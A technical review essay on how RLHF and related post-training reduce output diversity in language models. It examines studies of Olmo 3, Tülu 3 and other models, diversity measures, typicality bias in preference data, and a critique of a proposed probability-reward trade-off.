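GX-Chen and colleagues' clearest case of collapse comes from a task where their theory predicts none. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Under ordinary training across a range of β values, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

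Both numbers have the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, these runs ended far from that optimum. Comparing two answers with equal rewards can separate the two causes of collapse, because any change in their odds comes from imperfect training.

The objective does little to prevent this loss of diversity. Suppose the base model's correctly formatted answers are 60% ones and 40% twos, and β is 0.01. A model that always answers 1 falls short of the optimum by 0.01 × log(1/0.6), or about 0.005 points, whereas a badly formatted answer loses a full point. The training program also estimates the KL penalty from the model's own samples, so once 2 stops appearing, no sample shows that it has become too rare.

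The two causes are hard to tell apart when the rewards are unequal and β is small. A model that always gave the third of the four replies would be 0.01 points below the optimum at β = 0.25 and 0.84 points below it at β = 1.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of how such runs collapse. They study a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, which training changes by following the gradient of average reward. Let aᵢ be the advantage of answer i, meaning its reward minus the current average. They prove that

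rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

Each answer's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the more common of two equally good answers pulls further ahead. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the first gets an update of 0.15 and the second only 0.10. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at about 82% and 17%.

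The effect is real, but the paper overstates it by claiming that collapse is inevitable under any optimisation algorithm, with odds that grow exponentially. In the example, the advantage shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, and the odds between the correct answers eventually grow only with the square root of training time. If all answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change.

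The result also depends on the training algorithm. In the same simple model, natural policy gradient, a method that corrects each step for its effect on the output distribution, changes log(pᵢ/pⱼ) at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ. The relative odds of two answers with equal reward therefore stay constant. The paper's abstract describes this rule, but the theorem proves the other one. Without a KL penalty, natural policy gradient moves the model along the path of ideal aligned distributions, with training time in place of λ, so stopping early has the same effect as a larger β.

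The title's claim that expected return causes collapse also needs a qualification. When several answers tie for the highest reward and there is no penalty, every mixture of them is optimal, including an even one. Maximising average reward then allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the training dynamics determine which mixture results. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum, p+. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse, but if it is strong enough to hold the model at p+, the model is at the objective's optimum.

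One of their experiments fits this reading. A program moves through a grid to one of two goals with equal reward, and 35 paths lead to the first but only 7 to the second. An entropy bonus over whole paths favours making all paths equally likely, in which case the program would reach the first goal 83% of the time. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, it reached that goal almost 100% of the time.

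Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the current group of samples. In the simple model, this leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards, so equally good answers become equally common. They tested it with Gemma-3 4B on problems with many valid solutions and measured the share of solutions that the trained model could find:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
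|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large improvements, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so some of GRPO's low coverage may come from an imbalance in the prior rather than from collapse during training. The method also suits checkable tasks better than preference training. If all the sampled answers differ in wording, each has the same frequency and the scaling does nothing. Probabilities proportional to reward also make no sense for Bradley–Terry scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the scores equally valid but changes the probabilities.

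For larger models, researchers track entropy during training instead of comparing odds. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives that one step of natural policy gradient changes entropy by about −η × Cov(log q, a), where q is the current model, a is the advantage and η here is the step size. This is another form of the third rate in the earlier table. Entropy falls when the answers the model already favours have high rewards, and it can rise when the rewarded answers are rare, as *LightReasoner* (2025) also points out.

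The rule predicts poorly in real training runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between these covariances and the measured changes in entropy, and suggests that this is because the optimiser in the theory differs from the one in use. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that even numerical precision significantly affects how entropy behaves. A formula for p+ can't predict this kind of effect, so a trained model's diversity has to be measured.

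## How much diversity aligned models lose, and where

Researchers estimate how much diversity a trained model has lost by sampling several replies to each prompt and measuring how much they differ. They have several ways to measure this, and a model can look more diverse by one and less diverse by another.

### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are single words or short sequences of words. One of them divides the number of distinct words in a set of replies by the total number of words. Suppose two models each suggest a dinner three times:

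| Model | Replies | Distinct words | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Make spaghetti." / "Pasta sounds good tonight." / "How about some linguine?" | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| B | "You could make soup." / "You could make curry." / "You could make pizza." | 6 of 12 | 3 |

Model A's replies are more diverse in their words, while model B's contain more distinct ideas. A semantic-cluster measure counts the ideas. A person or a program groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the number of groups.

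Embedding measures compare replies without sorting them into groups. They average the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the replies' embeddings over all pairs. The Vendi score uses the same similarities but gives an effective number of different replies. It is calculated by dividing the similarity matrix by the number of replies, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. For 16 replies, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all unrelated.

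These measures can disagree too. Suppose one model's 16 replies form two unrelated groups of eight identical replies, and another's form four groups of four identical replies, with a similarity of 0.5 between groups.

| Replies | Average distance | Groups | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups | 0.53 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Four related groups | 0.40 | 4 | 2.9 |

All of these compare replies to the same prompt, while across-prompt diversity compares replies to different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no diversity within a prompt but may have plenty across prompts.

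Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of diversity in an early study, *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found that RLHF reduced both in summarisation, on several lexical and semantic measures, but found no meaningful difference in instruction following. The size of the loss already seemed to depend on the task.

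### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed account of where the loss happens comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The 13 models in the study all have 7 billion parameters and all descend from the same base model:

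- The Think line learns to reason before answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follow.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and trains on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
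- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO. Its six models apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different kinds of reward.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They compared only the final answers, without the reasoning traces. They measured diversity with distinct n-grams, embedding distance, the Vendi score and a logical measure, which uses a classifier that labels whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other.

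The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. All models used a temperature of 0.6, which is lower than the setting recommended for the base model. At the recommended setting, the base model's distance is 0.37, so using 0.6 for every model slightly understates the loss of diversity.

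RL-Zero's high score doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% on the first attempt and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, so training had hardly changed them. One RL-Zero variant, trained longer on code, did learn much more, scoring 66.5% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as before, but its correct answers became more alike, with a distance of 0.07 between them, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

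For stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models say the same thing in varied words. This may be only part of the explanation, because repetition within a single story also lowers the n-gram score. If the base model's stories often loop, as GPT-2's did, the base model would score low even if no two of its stories were alike.

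### Training data or answer format?

The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but they lose diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The Think model imitates two teachers that write alike, so it learns a narrow range of answers during SFT and has little diversity left for DPO to remove. The Instruct model learns from broader data and keeps more variety until DPO reduces it.

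The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the two lines also differ in starting point and in the use of reasoning traces. The Instruct line starts from the Think checkpoint, so its diversity first fell to 38% of the base model's and then rose to 62% during its own SFT. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same base model on equal numbers of answers, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten. The rise does show that further training can restore lost diversity.

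The researchers also tested whether the answer format reduced diversity, since reasoning first might steer a model to the same conclusion each time. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. They report that this recovered diversity "in no case" and conclude that the loss lies in the weights.

Their own figures for summaries contradict this. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, its average distance on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose on the two sets of news summaries. But a model judge preferred the TL;DR summaries written without reasoning to human-written ones only 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those written with reasoning and 26.0% for the base model's. Much of the added variety may therefore consist of bad summaries.

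On the other 12 tasks, the average distance was practically unchanged. The Instruct models, which never write out their reasoning, are about as uniform as the Think models. This evidence supports the conclusion about the weights fairly well for most tasks, but it covers only final answers, and identical answers could still come from quite different reasoning.

### Convergence in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn to give similar answers during pretraining and that alignment only reveals or strengthens the habit. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the average cosine similarity after each stage, for Olmo 3 and for Tülu 3, a family built on Meta's Llama 3.1:

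| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Similarity is already high after SFT, and Fortier and colleagues describe the later changes as modest. But DPO removed about a third of the distance that remained after SFT in the Tülu models and about a seventh in the Olmo models, compared with 37% in the Instruct line that Karouzos and colleagues studied. The table has no figure for the base models, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT caused.

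The other experiments address this with metaphors on five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model then had clear favourites for most of the five topics, such as "time is a river", although no training example used them. Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data, either a typical one or an odd one about food, such as time as a sandwich. These are the shares of the favourite metaphor when they trained all of the model's weights:

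| Topic and favourite | No example | One typical example | One food example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model never used the food metaphors, and Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. In the table, a single odd example reduced the favourite's share on every topic, by 47 points for nostalgia, which counts against their suggestion that more diverse training data might not help much. The effect was smaller with a lighter form of fine-tuning, where the average share fell from 39% to 32%.

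Base models can converge without any fine-tuning. The Llama 3.1 base model gave varied completions to the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before this opening, the model wrote about a river 87% of the time. With the same prefix, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 used "thief" in 85% and 76% of completions. Convergence was weaker on other topics, and the most common metaphor for nostalgia never exceeded 31%.

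The examples in the prompt also affected diversity. "River" appeared in 82% of the Llama model's completions when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, but in only 27% when it contained three less conventional ones.

These results fit with the large drop that Karouzos and colleagues measured. A base model can continue a request in many ways, only one of which is a chatbot's reply. Suppose the base model treats a request for a metaphor about time as the start of a poem, a joke, a school exercise or a chatbot's answer, each with a probability of 25%. It uses "river" 90% of the time as a chatbot and 10% of the time otherwise, or 30% overall. Fine-tuning that only teaches the model to answer as a chatbot would raise the share to 90%. Alignment would then reduce the variety users see, even though the model already preferred "river" when answering as a chatbot.

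The prompts explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. Karouzos and colleagues compared models on ordinary task prompts, while Fortier and colleagues looked for prompts that make a base model behave like an assistant. It is less certain that pretraining on human writing created the preference, because recent pretraining data may include chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needs less prompting to converge.

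### Models that are more varied than people

Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead of with a base model. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, then divide the model's probability by the human one. The ratio is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so two people agree 50% of the time. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the ratio is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64.

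They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to answer as a member of it. On the surveys, three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and Qwen3.5-2B's was close to 1. On programming problems, where the ratio compares the average structural similarity of programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Qwen models were more varied than those from human programmers, while programs from both Gemma models were less varied.

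A ratio below 1 is consistent with the finding that alignment reduces diversity, because a model that starts with enough variety can lose half of it in training and still vary more than people do. The programming comparison may also overstate the variety of useful answers. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of their variety may come from different mistakes.

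The ratio also doesn't show whether the model gives each answer as often as people do. If 90% of people say yes and a model says no 90% of the time, the ratio is still exactly 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all the median ratios were within 10% of 1, and the programming results also moved towards 1 from above and below. Small amounts of data could make the ratio worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before falling. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution, q is the model's and the divergence is in nats. In the two-answer example, the gap is 0.32 and the bound is 0.71. A model that predicts human answers almost perfectly must therefore have nearly the right diversity, but the bound guarantees a gap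 below 0.05 only if the divergence is below 0.0025.

The effect of SFT on diversity depends on where the training answers come from. It makes a model's output less diverse when the answers come from two similar teachers, but can make it more diverse when they come from thousands of people.

### Typicality bias in preference data

Preference training makes outputs more uniform partly because its objective tends to concentrate on high rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the finding, annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Because of this typicality bias, a reward model can learn people's choices perfectly and still give conventional answers higher scores.

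Probable answers may also be correct more often, so the comparison has to hold correctness fixed to separate a preference for probable answers from a preference for correct ones. Even with correctness fixed, the more probable answer might be clearer or better organised, so part of the measured bias could reflect real quality.

The effect on the ideal aligned distribution follows from the formula for p+. Suppose the learned reward is s(y) + α log p(y), where s is what people would score without the bias, p is the prior and α is the strength of the bias. Then

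p+(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(s(y)/β)

The bias sharpens the prior as the power distribution does. With α = 0.1, annotators would choose an answer ten times as probable as an equally good rival about 56% of the time, a barely noticeable preference. But with β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so odds of 10 to 1 under the prior become 100 to 1. With β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and the rarer answer almost never appears.

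The remedy in the paper's title is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities and then pick from the list. This can help because the model writes the list as a single text, and a typical list of five jokes about coffee contains five different jokes, even if the most typical single joke is always the same. The method needs no retraining, but the probabilities the model writes down may not match how likely it is to give each answer.

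### Similarity between models

Switching to another model may not bring much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of more than 70 models, and they report 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, the share was still 61%.

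The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

It is hard to say what counts as high similarity. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but these pairs mostly answer different requests. Jiang and colleagues note that these scores are only a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Two relevant answers to the same request share a topic, and sometimes the request supplies the wording. One of the paper's examples asks for a description of slim phone cases with bold designs, so it isn't surprising that different models wrote about "bold" designs.

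Other studies provide better comparisons. In the Olmo 3 study, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.68 for the base model and 0.88 for the final Think model. That study used different prompts and a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues, so the values aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a large part of a high score comes from the shared prompt. Fortier and colleagues used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues and found average similarities of 0.69 to 0.91 between metaphors that shared an image. A score of 0.8 is therefore within the range for such short texts with the same central idea, but it may mean much less for long answers.

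The metaphors therefore give stronger evidence of repetition than the overall similarity scores do, because one can count the ideas in them. Answers from several people to the same 100 requests would show how much of the similarity is due to the models.

### When less diversity is an improvement

On questions with one right answer, a model's answers necessarily become less varied as it improves, because fewer of them are wrong. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between correct answers alone. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

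| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

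On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was wrong programs, while on IFEval, where many texts can satisfy an instruction about format, nearly all of it was variety among acceptable answers. The paper's text gives a share of only 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The comparison is also inexact because the measure can only be computed for problems with at least two correct answers, which for a weak base model are mainly the easier ones.

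How much it matters that correct solutions are alike depends on how people use the model. Training helps someone who asks once, since the final Think model solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt and the base model solved 56%. Training helps much less if they sample 16 answers and take the most common one, which raises the base model to 80.4% and the Think model only to 93.4%. The Think model gains little from this partly because it is already nearly always right, but accuracy isn't the only reason. On competition algebra, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49% on the first attempt. Taking the most common answer added about 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied.

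Uniform answers hurt accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers lowered the final Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%.

Stories have no wrong answers, so removing wrong answers can't explain why they became less diverse. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both final models, yet the model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The judge compares only two stories at a time, so its preferences don't reflect that the other 15 are much the same. Someone who reads a single story is probably better off with one from a final model, but a magazine that receives a thousand of them is not.

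Questions about contested values are harder still, because reasonable people disagree about which answers are good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and the annotators often disagreed. Reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on the answers that divided them. Karouzos and colleagues found that on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the embedding distance fell by 78% in both Olmo 3 lines. On their logical measure, the Think model's answers still showed slightly more contradiction than agreement, while the Instruct model's showed slightly more agreement than contradiction. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different points of view or inconsistency, and none of their measures identifies which views have disappeared.

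## The argument that probability and reward trade off, premise by premise

The four replies showed that alignment can lower average log-probability under the prior while raising average reward. Tan and colleagues claim a different trade-off, among texts that all come from a single aligned model, and derive it from a short proposition.

### The proposition and its proof

Draw N texts independently from an aligned model q+ and call them a corpus. Proposition 1 of Tan and colleagues states that, for any margin ε above zero,

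|average log p + average reward/β + C| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The averages run over the texts in the corpus, and

C = H(q+) − log Z

δ = V/(Nε²)

Here Z is the normalising constant in the formula for p+, and V is the variance of the information content −log q+(y). As N grows, δ goes to zero, so the sum of the two averages is almost certainly close to −C. The paper concludes from this that "the two quantities will trade off *linearly*".

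The proof has three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal aligned distribution gives log q+(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z for every text.
2. Averaging over the corpus gives average log p + average reward/β = average log q+ + log Z.
3. The average of −log q+ has the expected value H(q+) and, because the texts are independent, the variance V/N. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most its variance divided by ε², which here is V/(Nε²).

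In the four-reply example at β = 1, H(q+) is 1.20 and log Z is 0.94, so C is 0.26. The average log-probability of −1.50 and the average reward of 1.24 add up to −0.26, which equals −C. V is about 0.25, so in a corpus of 1,000 replies the probability that the sum differs from −0.26 by 0.1 or more is at most 2.5%.

Step 3 is the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) describes it as the law of large numbers applied to log-probabilities. The typical set consists of the corpora whose average information content is within ε of H(q+).

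### Is the aligned model really a reweighted prior?

Step 1 assumes that q+ equals p+, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) obtain the same distribution when the objective caps the KL divergence at a fixed value instead of penalizing it. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here.) They also study best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the prior and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each token depends only on a limited context and rewards add up along the text, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and p+ goes to zero as texts get longer. But n must grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats of divergence from the prior per token, a 100-token text needs an n of about 22,000.

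A trained model only approximates p+. Tan and colleagues can still make step 1 exact by replacing the reward model's score with the reward that the aligned model implies, but the proposition then applies only to that implied reward.

With the reward model's own scores, the sum still settles near a constant, which is lower than −C by KL(q+ ‖ p+). The sum of *any* two averages does the same, provided that both have finite expected values. For example, average log-probability plus the average number of commas in a text would also be nearly the same in every large corpus. Step 1 therefore only supplies the value of the constant, and the sum would be stable without it.

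### Finite entropy and finite variance

Chebyshev's inequality needs H(q+) and V to be finite, and not every language model satisfies this. Tan and colleagues give an example with a one-token vocabulary, in which a text of t tokens has probability

1/log₂(t + 1) − 1/log₂(t + 2)

These probabilities add up to one, so the model always stops, but 10% of its texts are longer than 1,022 tokens, 5% are longer than a million, and its entropy is infinite.

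A lower limit on the end-of-string probability rules out such long tails. If the model ends the text with probability at least c after every possible beginning, it produces a text of n or more tokens with probability at most (1 − c)ⁿ. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, prove that every Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, ends its texts with probability one. The argument also shows that Transformers have such a limit:

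1. Each token enters the network as a vector from a bounded set.
2. Attention takes weighted averages of vectors, and an average can't leave the range of the things it averages, however many there are. After a fixed number of layers, the hidden state therefore still lies in a bounded set that doesn't depend on the length of the text.
3. The end-of-string probability is a continuous function of the hidden state and is never zero. On a closed and bounded set, such a function has a smallest value, and that value is above zero.

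Other architectures can generate texts that never end. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network whose end-of-string probability at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is always positive but shrinks so fast that about 30% of its texts never end. The proof for Transformers, which Cotterell and colleagues also give in their textbook, doesn't establish how large the smallest end-of-string probability is, and it could be tiny. The proof also covers only the unadapted model, since a truncation rule can remove the end-of-string token.

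The step from this limit to finite entropy relies on Tan and colleagues' false claim that the sum of q+(y)^γ over all texts is finite for every γ between 0 and 1. As in their argument about global normalisation, they treat a bound on one text of length n as a bound on all texts of that length together. Take a model with two ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.45 at every step, and an end-of-string probability of 0.1. There are 2ⁿ texts of length n, so the sum is finite only if 2 × 0.45^γ is below 1, which means γ must be above about 0.87. The paper's proofs that entropy and variance are finite use γ = 1/2, where the sum in this example is infinite.

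The conclusion still holds despite the error. If a model's end-of-string probability has a positive lower bound, the sum is finite when γ is close enough to 1. The average of exp(t × information content) is then finite for some small positive t, so the entropy and the variance are finite too. In practice, a length limit also guarantees this, because it allows only finitely many texts.

The same fact gives a better bound than Chebyshev's. For a model of this kind, the probability that the average information content misses H(q+) by ε or more is at most

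2 exp(−sN)

where s is positive and depends on the model and on ε but not on N. For a corpus of 1,000 of the four replies and a margin of 0.1, this kind of bound gives less than one in ten million, compared with 2.5% from Chebyshev's inequality. Tan and colleagues point out that they have no universal value for s. A model that sometimes writes extremely long texts could have a very small one.

### Independent draws

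The remaining premise is that the texts are independent draws from q+. Answers to different prompts come from different distributions, each with its own entropy and Z, but the proof needs little change. For a fixed set of prompts, the constant is the average of the constants for the individual prompts.

Independence matters more when the argument is applied to a single text, because the tokens in a text depend on one another. Mudireddy and colleagues prove a related result for dependent tokens, which is that the average information per token in a long text is close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model used to generate it. That average can differ from text to text. Suppose a model begins by choosing at random between a plain style with 1 bit of entropy per token and an ornate style with 5. Each long text will average close to the entropy of its own style, so no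 single constant applies to all of them. The proposition therefore concerns corpora and does not establish how probability and reward are related among single texts.

### From a nearly constant sum to a trade-off

The law of large numbers fixes average log-probability and average reward separately, as well as the sum in the proposition. If only the sum were fixed, one average could rise only if the other fell, and one could choose between them. But across corpora of 2,000 replies drawn from the four, average log-probability has a mean of −1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.013, and average reward has a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The corpora therefore cluster around a single point, more tightly as N grows, rather than spreading along a line of possible trade-offs.

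Small differences between corpora remain, and they could still show a negative correlation. Whether they do can be worked out. Let Xᵢ be the log-probability of the i-th text under the prior and Yᵢ its reward. If the texts are independent draws from one distribution, then Xᵢ and Yⱼ have zero covariance whenever i and j differ, and only N of the N² pairs contribute to the covariance of the averages:

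Cov(average X, average Y) = N × Cov(X, Y)/N² = Cov(X, Y)/N

Var(average X) = Var(X)/N

Var(average Y) = Var(Y)/N

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The factors of N cancel, which leaves

correlation between corpus averages = correlation between single texts

Independent sampling from one model therefore cannot turn a positive correlation across single texts into a negative one across corpora of any size.

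The correlation between log-probability and reward can be negative or positive for the four replies. With their original rewards at β = 1, it is −0.75 for single replies, and so also for corpora. If the most probable reply instead has a reward of 2 and the third reply a reward of 0, the correlation becomes +0.78. Proposition 1 still holds, with the sum now settling at 0.86, but corpora with a higher average log-probability tend to have a higher average reward.

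It may seem odd that a sum can be nearly constant while its two parts rise and fall together. For any two quantities a and b,

Cov(a, b) = ½ × [Var(a + b) − Var(a) − Var(b)]

The covariance between average log-probability and average reward is negative only if the variance of their sum is less than their two variances added together. The proposition shows that the variance of the sum goes to zero as the corpus grows, but the two separate variances go to zero at the same rate. With the changed rewards, the variances are 0.20/N for average log-probability, 0.26/N for average reward and 0.82/N for the sum. The sum is nearly constant in a large corpus, but its variance is greater than the other two combined for every N, so the covariance is positive.

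If every corpus uses the same prompts and only the answers are new, the corpus-level correlation reflects only how probability and reward vary among answers to the same prompt. It can have the opposite sign from the correlation across all single texts, which also reflects that some prompts have more probable or higher-scoring answers than others. Reusing the prompts still gives no general reason to expect a negative correlation.

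Tan and colleagues published their paper in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. No published reply seems to have raised the objection about correlations, but anyone can check it with the few lines of algebra above.

### What the typical set contains

The paper's argument relies on the typical set, and the corpora in this set do lie close to a line. The set's definition restricts only the average of log q+, so it includes corpora with very unusual contents. For example, with the original rewards, a corpus of 83% third replies and 17% fourth replies is in the typical set for ε = 0.1. Its average reward is 1.83, which is 0.59 points higher than an ordinary corpus's, and its average log-probability is −2.08, which is 0.58 nats lower, consistent with the trade-off.

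The aligned model practically never produces such a corpus. For 100 replies, the probability of this mixture is below 1 in 10³⁰. Any particular sequence of replies with this mixture is about as probable as one with the ordinary mixture, but far more sequences have the ordinary mixture. The typical set has nearly all the probability, and nearly all of that belongs to corpora near a single point on the line.

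Selecting corpora can produce a negative correlation, but only if the selection is strict. For corpora of 1,000 replies with the changed rewards, the correlation is +0.78 before any selection. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a margin of 0.1 excludes almost no corpora and leaves the correlation unchanged. Keeping only the corpora whose sum lies within 0.001 of the constant, about 3% of them, would bring the correlation close to −1.

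### The step to sampling adaptors

Tan and colleagues also propose using sampling adaptors to control the trade-off. They reason that an adaptor changes the average log-probability under the prior, and that the constant sum then determines the average reward. They expect a high temperature to give less probable texts with higher reward, and top-k sampling to give more probable texts with lower reward. This part of the argument doesn't depend on random differences between corpora, because different adaptors can change the averages substantially.

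In an appendix, the paper derives what happens when a globally normalised truncation rule acts on the aligned model. The result is proportional to

F(y) × p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where F(y) is 1 if every token of the text survives and 0 otherwise. So truncating the aligned model would have the same effect as truncating the prior and then aligning it. The derivation assumes that the rule doesn't rescale the surviving probabilities and that it keeps exactly the same tokens in the prior and in the aligned model, whatever the text so far. Tan and colleagues present this as a simplified case meant to give an intuition.

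The second assumption is hard to defend, since alignment works by changing which texts are probable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes alignment as concentrating a model's probability. If so, nucleus sampling would often need fewer tokens to reach its threshold in the aligned model than in the prior.

When the sets differ, top-k sampling can have the opposite effect to the one Tan and colleagues predict, as an example with k = 2 shows. If each of the four replies is a single token, the two most probable are replies 1 and 2 in the prior, and replies 3 and 2 in the aligned model at β = 1. Truncating the prior and then aligning it would give an average log-probability of −1.01 and an average reward of 0.62. Truncating the aligned model, which is what a program does, gives −1.60 and 1.58. Compared with using no adaptor, the first method gives more probable texts with lower reward,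 as predicted, and the second gives less probable texts with higher reward.

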